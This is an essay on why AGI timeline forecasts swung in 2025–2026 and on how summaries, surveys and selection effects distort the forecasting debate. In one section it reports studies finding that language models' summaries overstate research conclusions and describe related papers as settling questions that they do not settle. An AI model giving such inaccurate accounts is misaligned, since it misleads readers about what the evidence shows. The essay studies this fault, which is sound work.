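Forecasts of when AGI would arrive jumped earlier and then later within a single year. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain why in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode recorded on January 29, 2026.

The first jump followed OpenAI's o1 and o3, the earliest reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They could do many things that older models had failed at badly. Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" in two or three years. *AI 2027* then reached a huge audience, though Wiblin thinks the excitement slightly exceeded what people, including the scenario's authors, believed.

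People then began to doubt that the reasoning models' skills would generalise. Companies had trained the models mainly on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers could be checked. Enthusiasts hoped their skill would carry over to messier work, as training models to follow instructions had done. By late 2025 the models were far better at mathematics and code but still couldn't book a flight or organise a successful event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had basically ruled out one plausible path to very fast progress and had lengthened his timeline.

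Analysts also worried about the cost of inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from running them for longer before they answered. Developers could increase that time from almost nothing to about a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to increase it to ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer.

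Reinforcement learning, the method behind the new models, looked inefficient too. A model makes a vast number of attempts at a hard problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. The only feedback is whether the final answer was right. A failed attempt may contain hundreds of pages of reasoning, with nothing to show which step went wrong.

Older doubts about fast AI progress also came back. Unlike a new employee, an AI model doesn't get better at a job over its first few months. AI companies do much more than write code, so free and instant programming might speed up their research only modestly. Improvements also get harder to find, so a company might need a lot of AI help just to keep its pace. Over the year, the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

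After giving this explanation, Wiblin said he wasn't confident in it. AI companies had first scaled up training on next-word prediction, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. Whenever a method eventually gave diminishing returns, the companies found another, but it was unclear whether they would do so again. Wiblin said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but thought 2028 was imaginable.

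### The February update

Within weeks, Wiblin had to add an update to the version 80,000 Hours published on Substack because opinion had completely reversed. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and both were much better at long programming tasks. Twelve days later, a cheaper Anthropic model matched or beat the bigger ones on important practical benchmarks. A Google engineer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had taken an hour to reproduce a prototype of something her team had spent a year exploring how to build.

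None of this refuted the January doubts about generalisation. Wiblin had already said that if AI became good at working alone, it would be because Anthropic had trained it specifically for that, not because skill at mathematics had spread by itself. The companies did train for it directly, which took more work than relying on generalisation would have. People who took "reasoning doesn't generalise" to mean "agents are years away" were wrong about agents, though the claim about reasoning was still correct.

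Wiblin also doubted that the underlying technology had sped up. Models might have improved at a steady rate until they became useful enough for real workplaces, when many people adopted them at once. That would look like sudden progress. He thought the mood had probably swung too far toward calm by October 2025 and was now swinging too far back.

### What happened to Ord's argument about cost

Much of the pessimism about costs drew on work by Toby Ord, and later evidence has affected different parts of that work differently. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. In one, giving the model 100 times more computing power to think with raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more computing power for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going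 from 20% to 80% would take two increases of 100 times each, or 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning.

Ord then estimated what it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Up to GPT-4, each generation had used about 100 times more computing power in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier research suggested that a hundredfold increase in training improves a model about as much as a roughly thousandfold increase in thinking, or three factors of ten. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, so matching the jump would take six, or a millionfold increase.

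This hadn't mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. If it adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, making it ten times bigger raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. He allowed for one more tenfold increase and then expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

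Wiblin told podcast listeners that reinforcement learning might be a millionth as efficient as pre-training. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives Ord's range as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient, so Wiblin had cited the extreme end.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts that reinforcement learning pays off largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, and that this reasoning costs money every time. Its main objection is that Ord had looked at the newest models at launch prices. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, took 43 million tokens (words or parts of words) in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five in a year. Epoch AI roughly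 estimates that costs overall fall five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years, and at the slower rate $2,000. Epoch AI warned that the fall might slow, and that benchmarks may overstate how capable small, cheap models are.

It also objected to the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there were few data points, and better algorithms can make the line steeper. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The conclusion is very sensitive to the slope, because doubling it halves the number of factors of ten, so 10,000 becomes 100 and a million becomes a thousand.

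Later evidence supports one of Ord's assumptions fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that cutting training computation by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much thinking, and Ord had in effect assumed 32. But it also finds that extra thinking eventually stops helping, and that models with more training do better however long they think. These findings fit poorly with Ord's wider view in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which started from the premise that training computation had stopped growing. Todd found in October 2026 that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and the software around models had all continued to produce gains. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

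So the slowdown that many people inferred from Ord's argument didn't happen. It is less clear why, because companies keep the relevant figures secret. The slope may always have been better than it looked on the charts, better algorithms may have improved it, or companies may have spent more. Even if Ord's arithmetic was right about o1, it may be a poor guide to GPT-6.

### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

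Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and that AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030.

Some of his reasons were new measurements. He cited METR's report on Anthropic and OpenAI's finding that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers had gone from about $1,000 of AI use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. He also cited Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because spending shows how much researchers use AI, not how much faster their research goes, and the other two are not fully separate evidence, since both describe Anthropic.

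Progress in mathematics did more to change Patel's view of what AI needs to be able to do. Ord had objected that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding as well as settled conjectures, whereas AI companies mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by testing it.

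A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that somebody has to define "better", and that turning vague goals into scores a model can't game is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggested several scores, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These seem sensible for comparing today's models, but it is still unclear whether they would stay sensible with thousands of AIs working to raise them. Patel also stood by his earlier complaint, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "it can't be my video editor".

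Erdil has also changed his forecast, even though he took the sceptical side in the November debate. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected AGI to take another three decades. His median for full automation is now 2040, which is about fifteen years earlier if AGI and full automation mean roughly the same thing. For 2027, he expects AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions are easier to check.

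The meaning of "long timelines" has changed. Wiblin cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who noted in 2025 that well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun had gone from thinking human-level AI was decades away, if it came at all, to saying it was about ten years away. Someone who agreed with "the people with long timelines" in 2020 and still does may have changed their forecast by decades without noticing.

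### How much of the movement followed evidence

The best continuous record of the swings is the Metaculus forecast for a fixed question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). The question requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to catch it out, among other tests. Wiblin gave two of the readings below. The others come from Metaculus pages, including a copy from February 2025 and one that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

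| When | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Mid-to-late 2026 | November 2030 |

The median first moved later by more than three and a half years, then earlier by three years, ending close to where it had been in February 2025. But these shifts are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In February 2025, the middle half of their distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038, a range that includes every date in the table.

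The forecast would have lengthened somewhat even without bad news. If the February forecasters gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving within a year, they should have spread that 10% over the later years when it didn't arrive. The new median would then be the date by which they had previously given it a 55% chance of arriving. They had put 25% of their probability on the eight years after April 2030, so the extra five percentage points could move the median by up to about a year and a half, perhaps a third of the total move.

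The doubts about generalisation and cost were also real evidence. They led people to expect a slowdown that didn't come, but a forecast can be wrong without being driven by mood. Changing a forecast because of the older worries is more suspicious, since it was already common knowledge in 2024 that models don't learn on the job and that AI companies do more than write code. People who had already taken this into account had little reason to change their forecasts when others started talking about it more. A year without visible progress on learning was some new evidence, though probably not much. The size of the swings in forecasts is a separate warning sign, and there are formal tests for it.

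Measured capabilities gave little reason for the gloom. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. GPT-5, which many commentators called a failure, was right on the faster trend. Wiblin thought progress might instead have been steady over the longer record, since there were few data points from 2022 and 2023. He also cited a study of forecasts that people who were fairly optimistic about AI had made at the start of 2025. On average, they were about right on benchmarks but expected leading AI companies' annual revenue to reach $16 billion, when it actually reached $30 billion.

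The mood about AI can be a misleading measure of progress. In October 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast ran an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy titled "AGI is still a decade away". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to that same month. Nobody outside the company could have known this at the time. METR's estimate that the pace doubled is also shaky. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

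If METR is roughly right, the case for steady progress has itself started to go out of date. It was a good answer to people who said in 2025 that AI had stalled, but it is a weaker answer to Lifland and colleagues, who now expect the automated AI researchers that would have shocked Wiblin in January. Metaculus forecasters seem to have moved in a similar direction. Between October 2025 and their latest forecast, their date for a weaker form of general AI moved only from August to September 2027, while the gap between that and full general AI shrank from about six years to three.

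## What a summary of the debate leaves out

Few people who follow the debate about AI read the original forecasts and the replies to them. Most rely on news stories, survey headlines, podcasts and, increasingly, chatbots. This is reasonable, because nobody can hold all the interacting arguments in mind, and many of them are outdated within a few months.

A short version can also improve an argument by exposing it to criticism. Karnofsky and some colleagues came to suspect that this could be the most important century in history. They discussed the idea with AI researchers and economists, but Karnofsky recalls that they couldn't state it concretely enough to give anyone a fair chance to refute it. So they worked hard on long technical reports, and he then wrote short posts about the reports, partly hoping that a better-known argument would attract more critics.

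### Karnofsky's one-table summary

One of those 2021 posts reduces nine papers and reports to a single table. Three of the nine give the probability of very advanced AI by particular years.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
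| Karnofsky's own view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors ignores nearly everything about AI except how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded yet.

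In 2022, Simon and Vasco checked Karnofsky's table against the three original sources as part of a red-team exercise, in which people look for faults in someone else's work. They reported in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* that the numbers matched once rounded. Any table of this size would leave out most of what his omits.

A summary leaves out the uncertainty within each source. In a companion post, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives Davidson's range for 2036 as 1–18%, with 8% as the best guess, but the table has only the 8%. Cotra thought a person could defend anything from about 2% to 45% for the same year, and that a reasonable person's median could fall anywhere from 2040 to 2090.

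The forecasts in the three sources are also about different things. The survey was about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cotra's forecast was about AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson's was about a computer program that does virtually any mental task as well as a person, for no more money. Karnofsky admitted in a footnote that he had simplified by presenting them as one set of probabilities. He thought the numbers were probably too low for the AI he had in mind, which automates the work of advancing science and technology, but he didn't consider this a major issue. Simon and Vasco wanted him to justify that, and to define his own term more exactly.

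Karnofsky didn't explain how much weight he gave each source, so an unstated premise connects the first three rows of the table to the last. A simple average of the three forecasts for 2100 is 57%, or 75% without Davidson's. Karnofsky's two-thirds lies between these, and implies a weight of about 15% for Davidson's report if he weighted the other two equally. There is a case for a low weight, since Karnofsky used that report as a starting point to revise in light of the facts about AI, not as a finished forecast. But a reader who would give it a third of the weight disagrees with him about something important and can't see that from the table.

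Simon and Vasco tried to fill the gap by fitting curves to the three forecasts and combining them in several ways. Their combined estimates for 2060 ranged from 27% to 41%, all below Karnofsky's 50%. They still called his figure reasonable because two of the three sources were near 50% for that year, which is a fairly forgiving standard.

The nine sources are also less independent than they look. Cotra's report draws on another of the nine, about how much computation the brain does, and much of one study of economic growth reappears in another. Six came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, as he disclosed. Anyone who treats them as nine independent reasons to take short timelines seriously will count some of the evidence twice.

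The opposing case lost the most in the summary. Karnofsky's companion post sets out a strong objection to his view. Humans have existed for at least 500 centuries, and if their future is as long as their past, the chance that any given century is the most important one is at most 1 in 1,000. It could be as low as 1 in 100,000. He replied that the present is more special than that because technological civilization is very recent, but this raised the chance only to about 1 in 1,000, which he conceded was still roughly 100 times lower than his own estimate of 15–30%. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to even 15% requires further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 176. Karnofsky went on to offer some, such as how recently people began working on AI. For this objection, the table gives only his reply, that there are many reasons to think this century is special, and omits the gap he conceded.

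A summary can also easily omit the date of an estimate, though Karnofsky gave the date of his. When he published the table in September 2021, the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence was 2055, but by the end of May 2022 it had moved to 2040. Someone who quotes "50% by 2060" now is using a judgement made before ChatGPT was released.

Checking a summary can introduce new mistakes. A commenter pointed out that Simon and Vasco had swapped Cotra's earliest and latest medians in their own table. They also said the survey and Cotra's report gave longer timelines than Davidson's, when both gave much shorter ones.

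### Conditions and dates that go missing elsewhere

Forecasts often include both an overall estimate and an estimate for a particular scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert's forecast for the years to 2030 was 3.5%. The overall forecast is lower partly because the median expert gave rapid progress only a 10% chance. The 3.5% figure is a better starting point for a reader who thinks rapid progress is likely, but a headline about "what economists expect" will usually contain the 2.5%.

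The date of a forecast matters because it can become outdated within weeks. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, so more than four-fifths of the predicted rise had happened before the survey closed.

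An earlier survey also became outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median prediction that AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, new models did so well that the institute warned in the same post that the experts were probably underestimating progress by a lot.

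Academic papers about AI tend to be out of date when they appear, because they take about a year to publish and companies release new models every few weeks or months. *Frontier Lag* (2026) is an audit of more than 18,000 papers that compares the claims in their abstracts with the models the researchers tested. In one example, researchers tested a cheap 2023 model in 2024, without reasoning or tools, and people cite their paper in 2026. If the abstract only refers to what "large language models" can't do, readers who use 2026 models can't tell from it that the results are about a much older one.

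### Why a group is harder to summarise than a person

A group may accept two premises but not the conclusion they lead to, even though a person who accepted both and saw the connection would normally accept the conclusion. Suppose three experts agree that AI will transform the economy by 2035 if and only if two claims are both true: AI will automate AI research by 2030, and this would make progress much faster.

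| | AI research automated by 2030 | Automation makes progress much faster | Economy transformed by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A journalist who asked about the premises could correctly report that most experts accept the case for a transformed economy, while one who asked about the conclusion could correctly report that most reject it.

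No voting rule fully solves this problem. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that a rule can't treat all people alike and all claims alike and still always turn consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view. Whoever summarises the group's views has to give up at least one of these conditions, usually by deciding whether the premises or the conclusion matters more.

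Averaging experts' probabilities for each premise can also misrepresent what they believe about the conclusion. Suppose one expert gives the first premise a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance, and another does the reverse. If each treats the premises as independent, both reach 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, for the conclusion. But their average for each premise is 50%, which gives the conclusion 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, nearly three times what either of them believes.

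The two methods differ because of how the experts' credences vary together:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is the average, across experts, of each expert's difference from the mean on the first premise multiplied by their difference from the mean on the second. Here both experts are 0.4 above the mean on one premise and 0.4 below it on the other, so the covariance is −0.16 and the average for the conclusion is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, or 9%. If instead one expert gave both premises 90% and the other gave both 10%, each premise would still average 50%, but the experts' answers for the conclusion would be 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Readers of a survey that publishes only the average for each premise can't tell these two groups apart, although the second group's average confidence in the conclusion is more than four times the first's.

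9% may not be the right number to take from the first pair, even though both experts would endorse it. Perhaps the first expert knows a great deal about the first premise and little about the second, and the other expert the reverse. A reader who trusted each of them on their own subject would get 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If each were instead an authority on the premise they doubted, the answer would be 1%. The summary "Experts agree on 9%" is true, but it leaves out that they disagree about both premises, so their estimates will diverge as soon as there is news about either one. If the first premise turns out to be true, the first expert will move to 10% and the other to 90%.

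Real surveys also hide disagreement when they report only the median. In the first three rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post on the results, reports that the most optimistic quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and the least optimistic quarter at about 30% or less. AI solved one of the problems about a year after the survey, so the optimists' forecasts now look much better than the pessimists', a difference that the median doesn't show.

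Breaking the panel down by profession wouldn't have shown this. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy on every question that bore on the speed of progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, little more than chance would produce. The common view that economists are sceptical and engineers excitable therefore doesn't explain why the experts disagreed so much.

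### The dispute over 23% and 28%

The same post was central to an argument about what the institute had asked. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose forecasts for 2040 and 2050 appear earlier. As first published in November 2025, the post reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks.

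But the institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress in detail and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for the world. It hadn't asked how likely either scenario was.

A reader objected in the comments that a share of votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote, that doesn't mean Biden has a 55% chance of winning. The objection is correct, and the two numbers can be far apart. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and is sure that everyone will choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't. That panelist should expect "rapid" to get 23% of the votes on average. Another panelist gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it even if it hadn't. This panelist should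 expect the same share, because 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

The same critic had also pointed out that panelists had to divide their answers among three scenarios according to which was the "best match", so a world with much less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. This matters because even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and runs robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. The post had summarized this as a useful assistant that falls short of transforming the world. Some readers thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option, while some panelists thought AI had already reached it.

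The institute accepted both points about wording. By early December 2025 it had changed the paper and the post, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and counting votes would settle the answer when a direct question could not. Asking about colleagues also gets useful information from a panelist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens. The researchers thought the mistake did little damage because it affected only one of 18 questions and their main findings had other support.

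The question had to be one that could be scored, because otherwise nobody could learn which panelists forecast well, but that doesn't make the answers usable as probabilities. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one respondent later said he had answered the simpler question by mistake. The 23% probably mixes answers to different questions, and no later change of wording can separate them. The institute could have avoided this by asking panelists for both their own probabilities and their predictions of the vote. A later survey with the same three scenarios was a partial improvement, because it did ask for a probability, though only the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice.

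The correction also didn't reach everyone who had read the original. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the chance the experts gave the technology leaders' timeline. An automatically generated summary under the corrected post still attributes to the experts "only a 23% chance" of very rapid progress.

### Summaries written by language models

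People now often first encounter an argument through an automatic summary like that one. The most thorough study of the accuracy of such summaries is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals. They looked for three changes: from the people in a study to a whole category of people, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation.

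Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Among the models' summaries of them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's did, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude 2, an older model, added none overall. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly raised the counts. ChatGPT-4o's rose to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds (not the probability) of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

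Peters and Chin-Yee apply a strict standard. They count changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" as an error, even if the drug does reduce pain, and they didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. This strictness seems right for forecasts about AI, because the argument is often entirely about the difference between "these models failed this test in 2024" and "AI can't do this". The study's date matters too, because its newest models were tested in March 2025. Anyone who now repeats that chatbots exaggerate up to 73% of the time is describing software that most people have stopped using.

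*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports a November 2026 test that found a different fault in current models. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers that a conference had just accepted. Peer reviewers had treated the questions as new, and the papers appeared after the models' training. Zyskind asked six leading models whether anyone had studied each question, keeping the paper that answered it out of their search results. When asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98% of the questions, but its ordinary answers said this clearly for only 8%. Usually it said the question was open but described related work as having answered most of it. The gap between the two kinds of answer was at least 30 percentage points for all six models.

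The ordinary answers also exaggerated what particular papers had shown. The models described a cited paper as nearly or fully answering one of the 40 questions 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the same models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. So the models could mostly recognize what a paper had established, but their summaries didn't reflect it. Across 22 models that read the same papers, those with higher scores on a general index of ability judged the questions more accurately but also had larger gaps between their judgments and their ordinary answers.

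Zyskind tested research questions in computer science, so the numbers may not apply to debates about AI timelines, but the error would be especially harmful there. Someone who asks a chatbot whether anyone has answered Ord's argument about the cost of reinforcement learning needs to know which parts of it Epoch AI's reply addressed. If the chatbot treated every related reply as a near-complete rebuttal, the debate would look settled when it isn't.

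Models may have even more trouble with the links between sources. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) evaluated literature reviews written by models and found that they tended to give superficial summaries of one work after another, most noticeably when the model could read a lot of text at once. The models were good at summarising single papers but struggled to combine several into one analysis. Dependence is lost here too, because separate summaries don't show which papers share a premise.

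Language models may also miss sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a test in which three models, asked to find the articles on a topic, missed more than 60% of the relevant ones. It cites another in which AI tools changed the meaning of a text when asked only to correct the grammar.

Zyskind's results suggest that asking models narrower questions produces clearer answers. When Zyskind built each answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers, Astra's share of clear answers rose from 8% to 95%. Telling the models to begin with their judgement helped much less, raising the share only from 52% to 63% in a version of the test where every model read the same papers, because the models then blurred the judgement in the paragraphs that followed. A reader can do something similar by giving a model the original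 text and asking whether that text supports one specific sentence, instead of asking for an overview.

### Reviews that come with a date

An outdated summary is less of a problem if readers know when the next one is coming. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, works this way. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Between them, the team published two short Key Updates because a year was too long to wait. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management. Medicine has similar "living" reviews, which researchers revise as new trials appear.

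The short updates let a reader see what has changed without rereading the whole review. But a change from one edition to the next can come from new evidence, new authors or a new way of phrasing a claim, and readers can't easily tell which. Asking the same people the same question again avoids most of that problem. In spring 2026, nine months after it first asked, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel again about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-level scale. The share of experts who thought a "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

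The institute's headline was that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations. This is true on average, as the experts' mean rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. But the headline leaves out that individual forecasts moved in both directions. Of the people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than that, and 11% went down by more than that.

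### Which uses are safe

A summary is a safe way to find out what people disagree about and which documents to read. Karnofsky's table does this well because it names its sources and keeps the survey, the cost estimate and the historical argument separate. Following one fixed question over time is also fairly safe if the same people answer it, and so is quoting a number with its question, condition and date. "In spring 2026 the median panelist expected AGI by 2050, assuming it comes this century" is clumsy, but it gives the reader a fair chance of interpreting the forecast correctly.

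Calculating with summarised numbers is much riskier. Nobody should multiply together the average credences for several premises, or take the average of forecasts of differently defined events, without going back to the individual answers. It is also unwise to judge an objection weak from a summary by someone who rejects it. Karnofsky stated the objection to his own view fairly and at length, but his table still left out a factor-of-100 gap. If a claim would change a decision, people should at least read the best opposing argument in its author's own words.

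## Why those who know an argument best tend to believe it

People who follow a long argument to the end are a selected group, and most of them would probably agree with it even if it were wrong. Many of the people who know the case for AI risk best are worried, but this is weaker evidence that the case is good than it may seem. The same selection limits what a reader can learn by asking people who have read a whole argument what they think of it, instead of relying on summaries.

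### Trammell's filter

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's description of how this selection works. Someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true, along with a first round of arguments for it. How compelling these seem depends partly on how strong they are and partly on chance. People who are unimpressed leave. The rest explain what still bothers them, a believer answers with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats.

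Suppose 1,000 people start and 60% of those who hear each round accept it.

| Round | Hear it | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

The 78 people who remain all believe the claim. Even if we include the 52 who rejected the last round, 60% of those who know the whole case believe the claim, compared with 8% of those who started. Trammell thinks most randomly chosen people would end up unpersuaded if they had to hear every round.

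The 922 sceptics left at five different points, and at each point most of the people who heard the same argument accepted it. A believer can therefore truthfully tell any of these sceptics that most people who have considered their objection think it is mistaken. Similarly, a majority of the three experts accepted each premise, but a majority rejected the conclusion. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) reports in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that some people who are very worried about AI say each newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting the case, so they can convince people, but only one at a time.

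The figures in the table don't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose that true claims have better arguments, so that 70% of people accept each round for a true claim and 50% for a false one. Of 1,000 people who heard a true claim, 168 would reach the end still believing it, compared with 31 of 1,000 who heard a false one. That difference would help someone judge the claim if they knew how many people had started, but hardly anyone does. A group of 168 believers could have started as 1,000 people who heard a true claim or about 5,400 who heard a false one. Everyone who stayed to the end agrees in both cases, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

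This can happen even if people don't hear the arguments in a fixed order. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, thought it would make little difference if people sampled all the arguments at different rates and eventually got fed up with the whole subject.

A bad first step can protect the later ones from criticism. The writer 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee scams, whose implausible stories put off everyone except the people most likely to pay. If only 10% of the 1,000 accepted the first round, and 60% accepted each round after that, 13 believers would remain. The number of sceptics who had heard anything beyond the first round would fall from 522 to 87. The ratio of these sceptics to believers would stay the same, but fewer people could write a good refutation, and one good refutation might be enough. An abrasive leader could have the same effect by putting off readers who would have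 found the mistakes. 1a3orn added that nobody in the group needs to intend any of this.

The filter is most misleading when an argument is a long chain, because rejecting one link is then a good reason to reject the conclusion. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that the case for AI catastrophe is not such a chain, since many paths lead to disaster and not all of his claims have to be true. If he is right, some sceptics gave up on the conclusion too early, after rejecting a claim it didn't need. But they still stopped studying the argument, so the agreement of those who continued is no more informative than before.

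### When a convincing argument is no evidence

A reader who knows about the filter might ignore what other people believe and judge only the arguments. Scott Alexander gave a reason to distrust this approach too, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The rebuttals to the rebuttals seemed just as convincing, and this went on for several more rounds.

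He escaped by reading other cranks, who variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept whatever archaeology professors believed. He calls this refusal to evaluate arguments epistemic learned helplessness.

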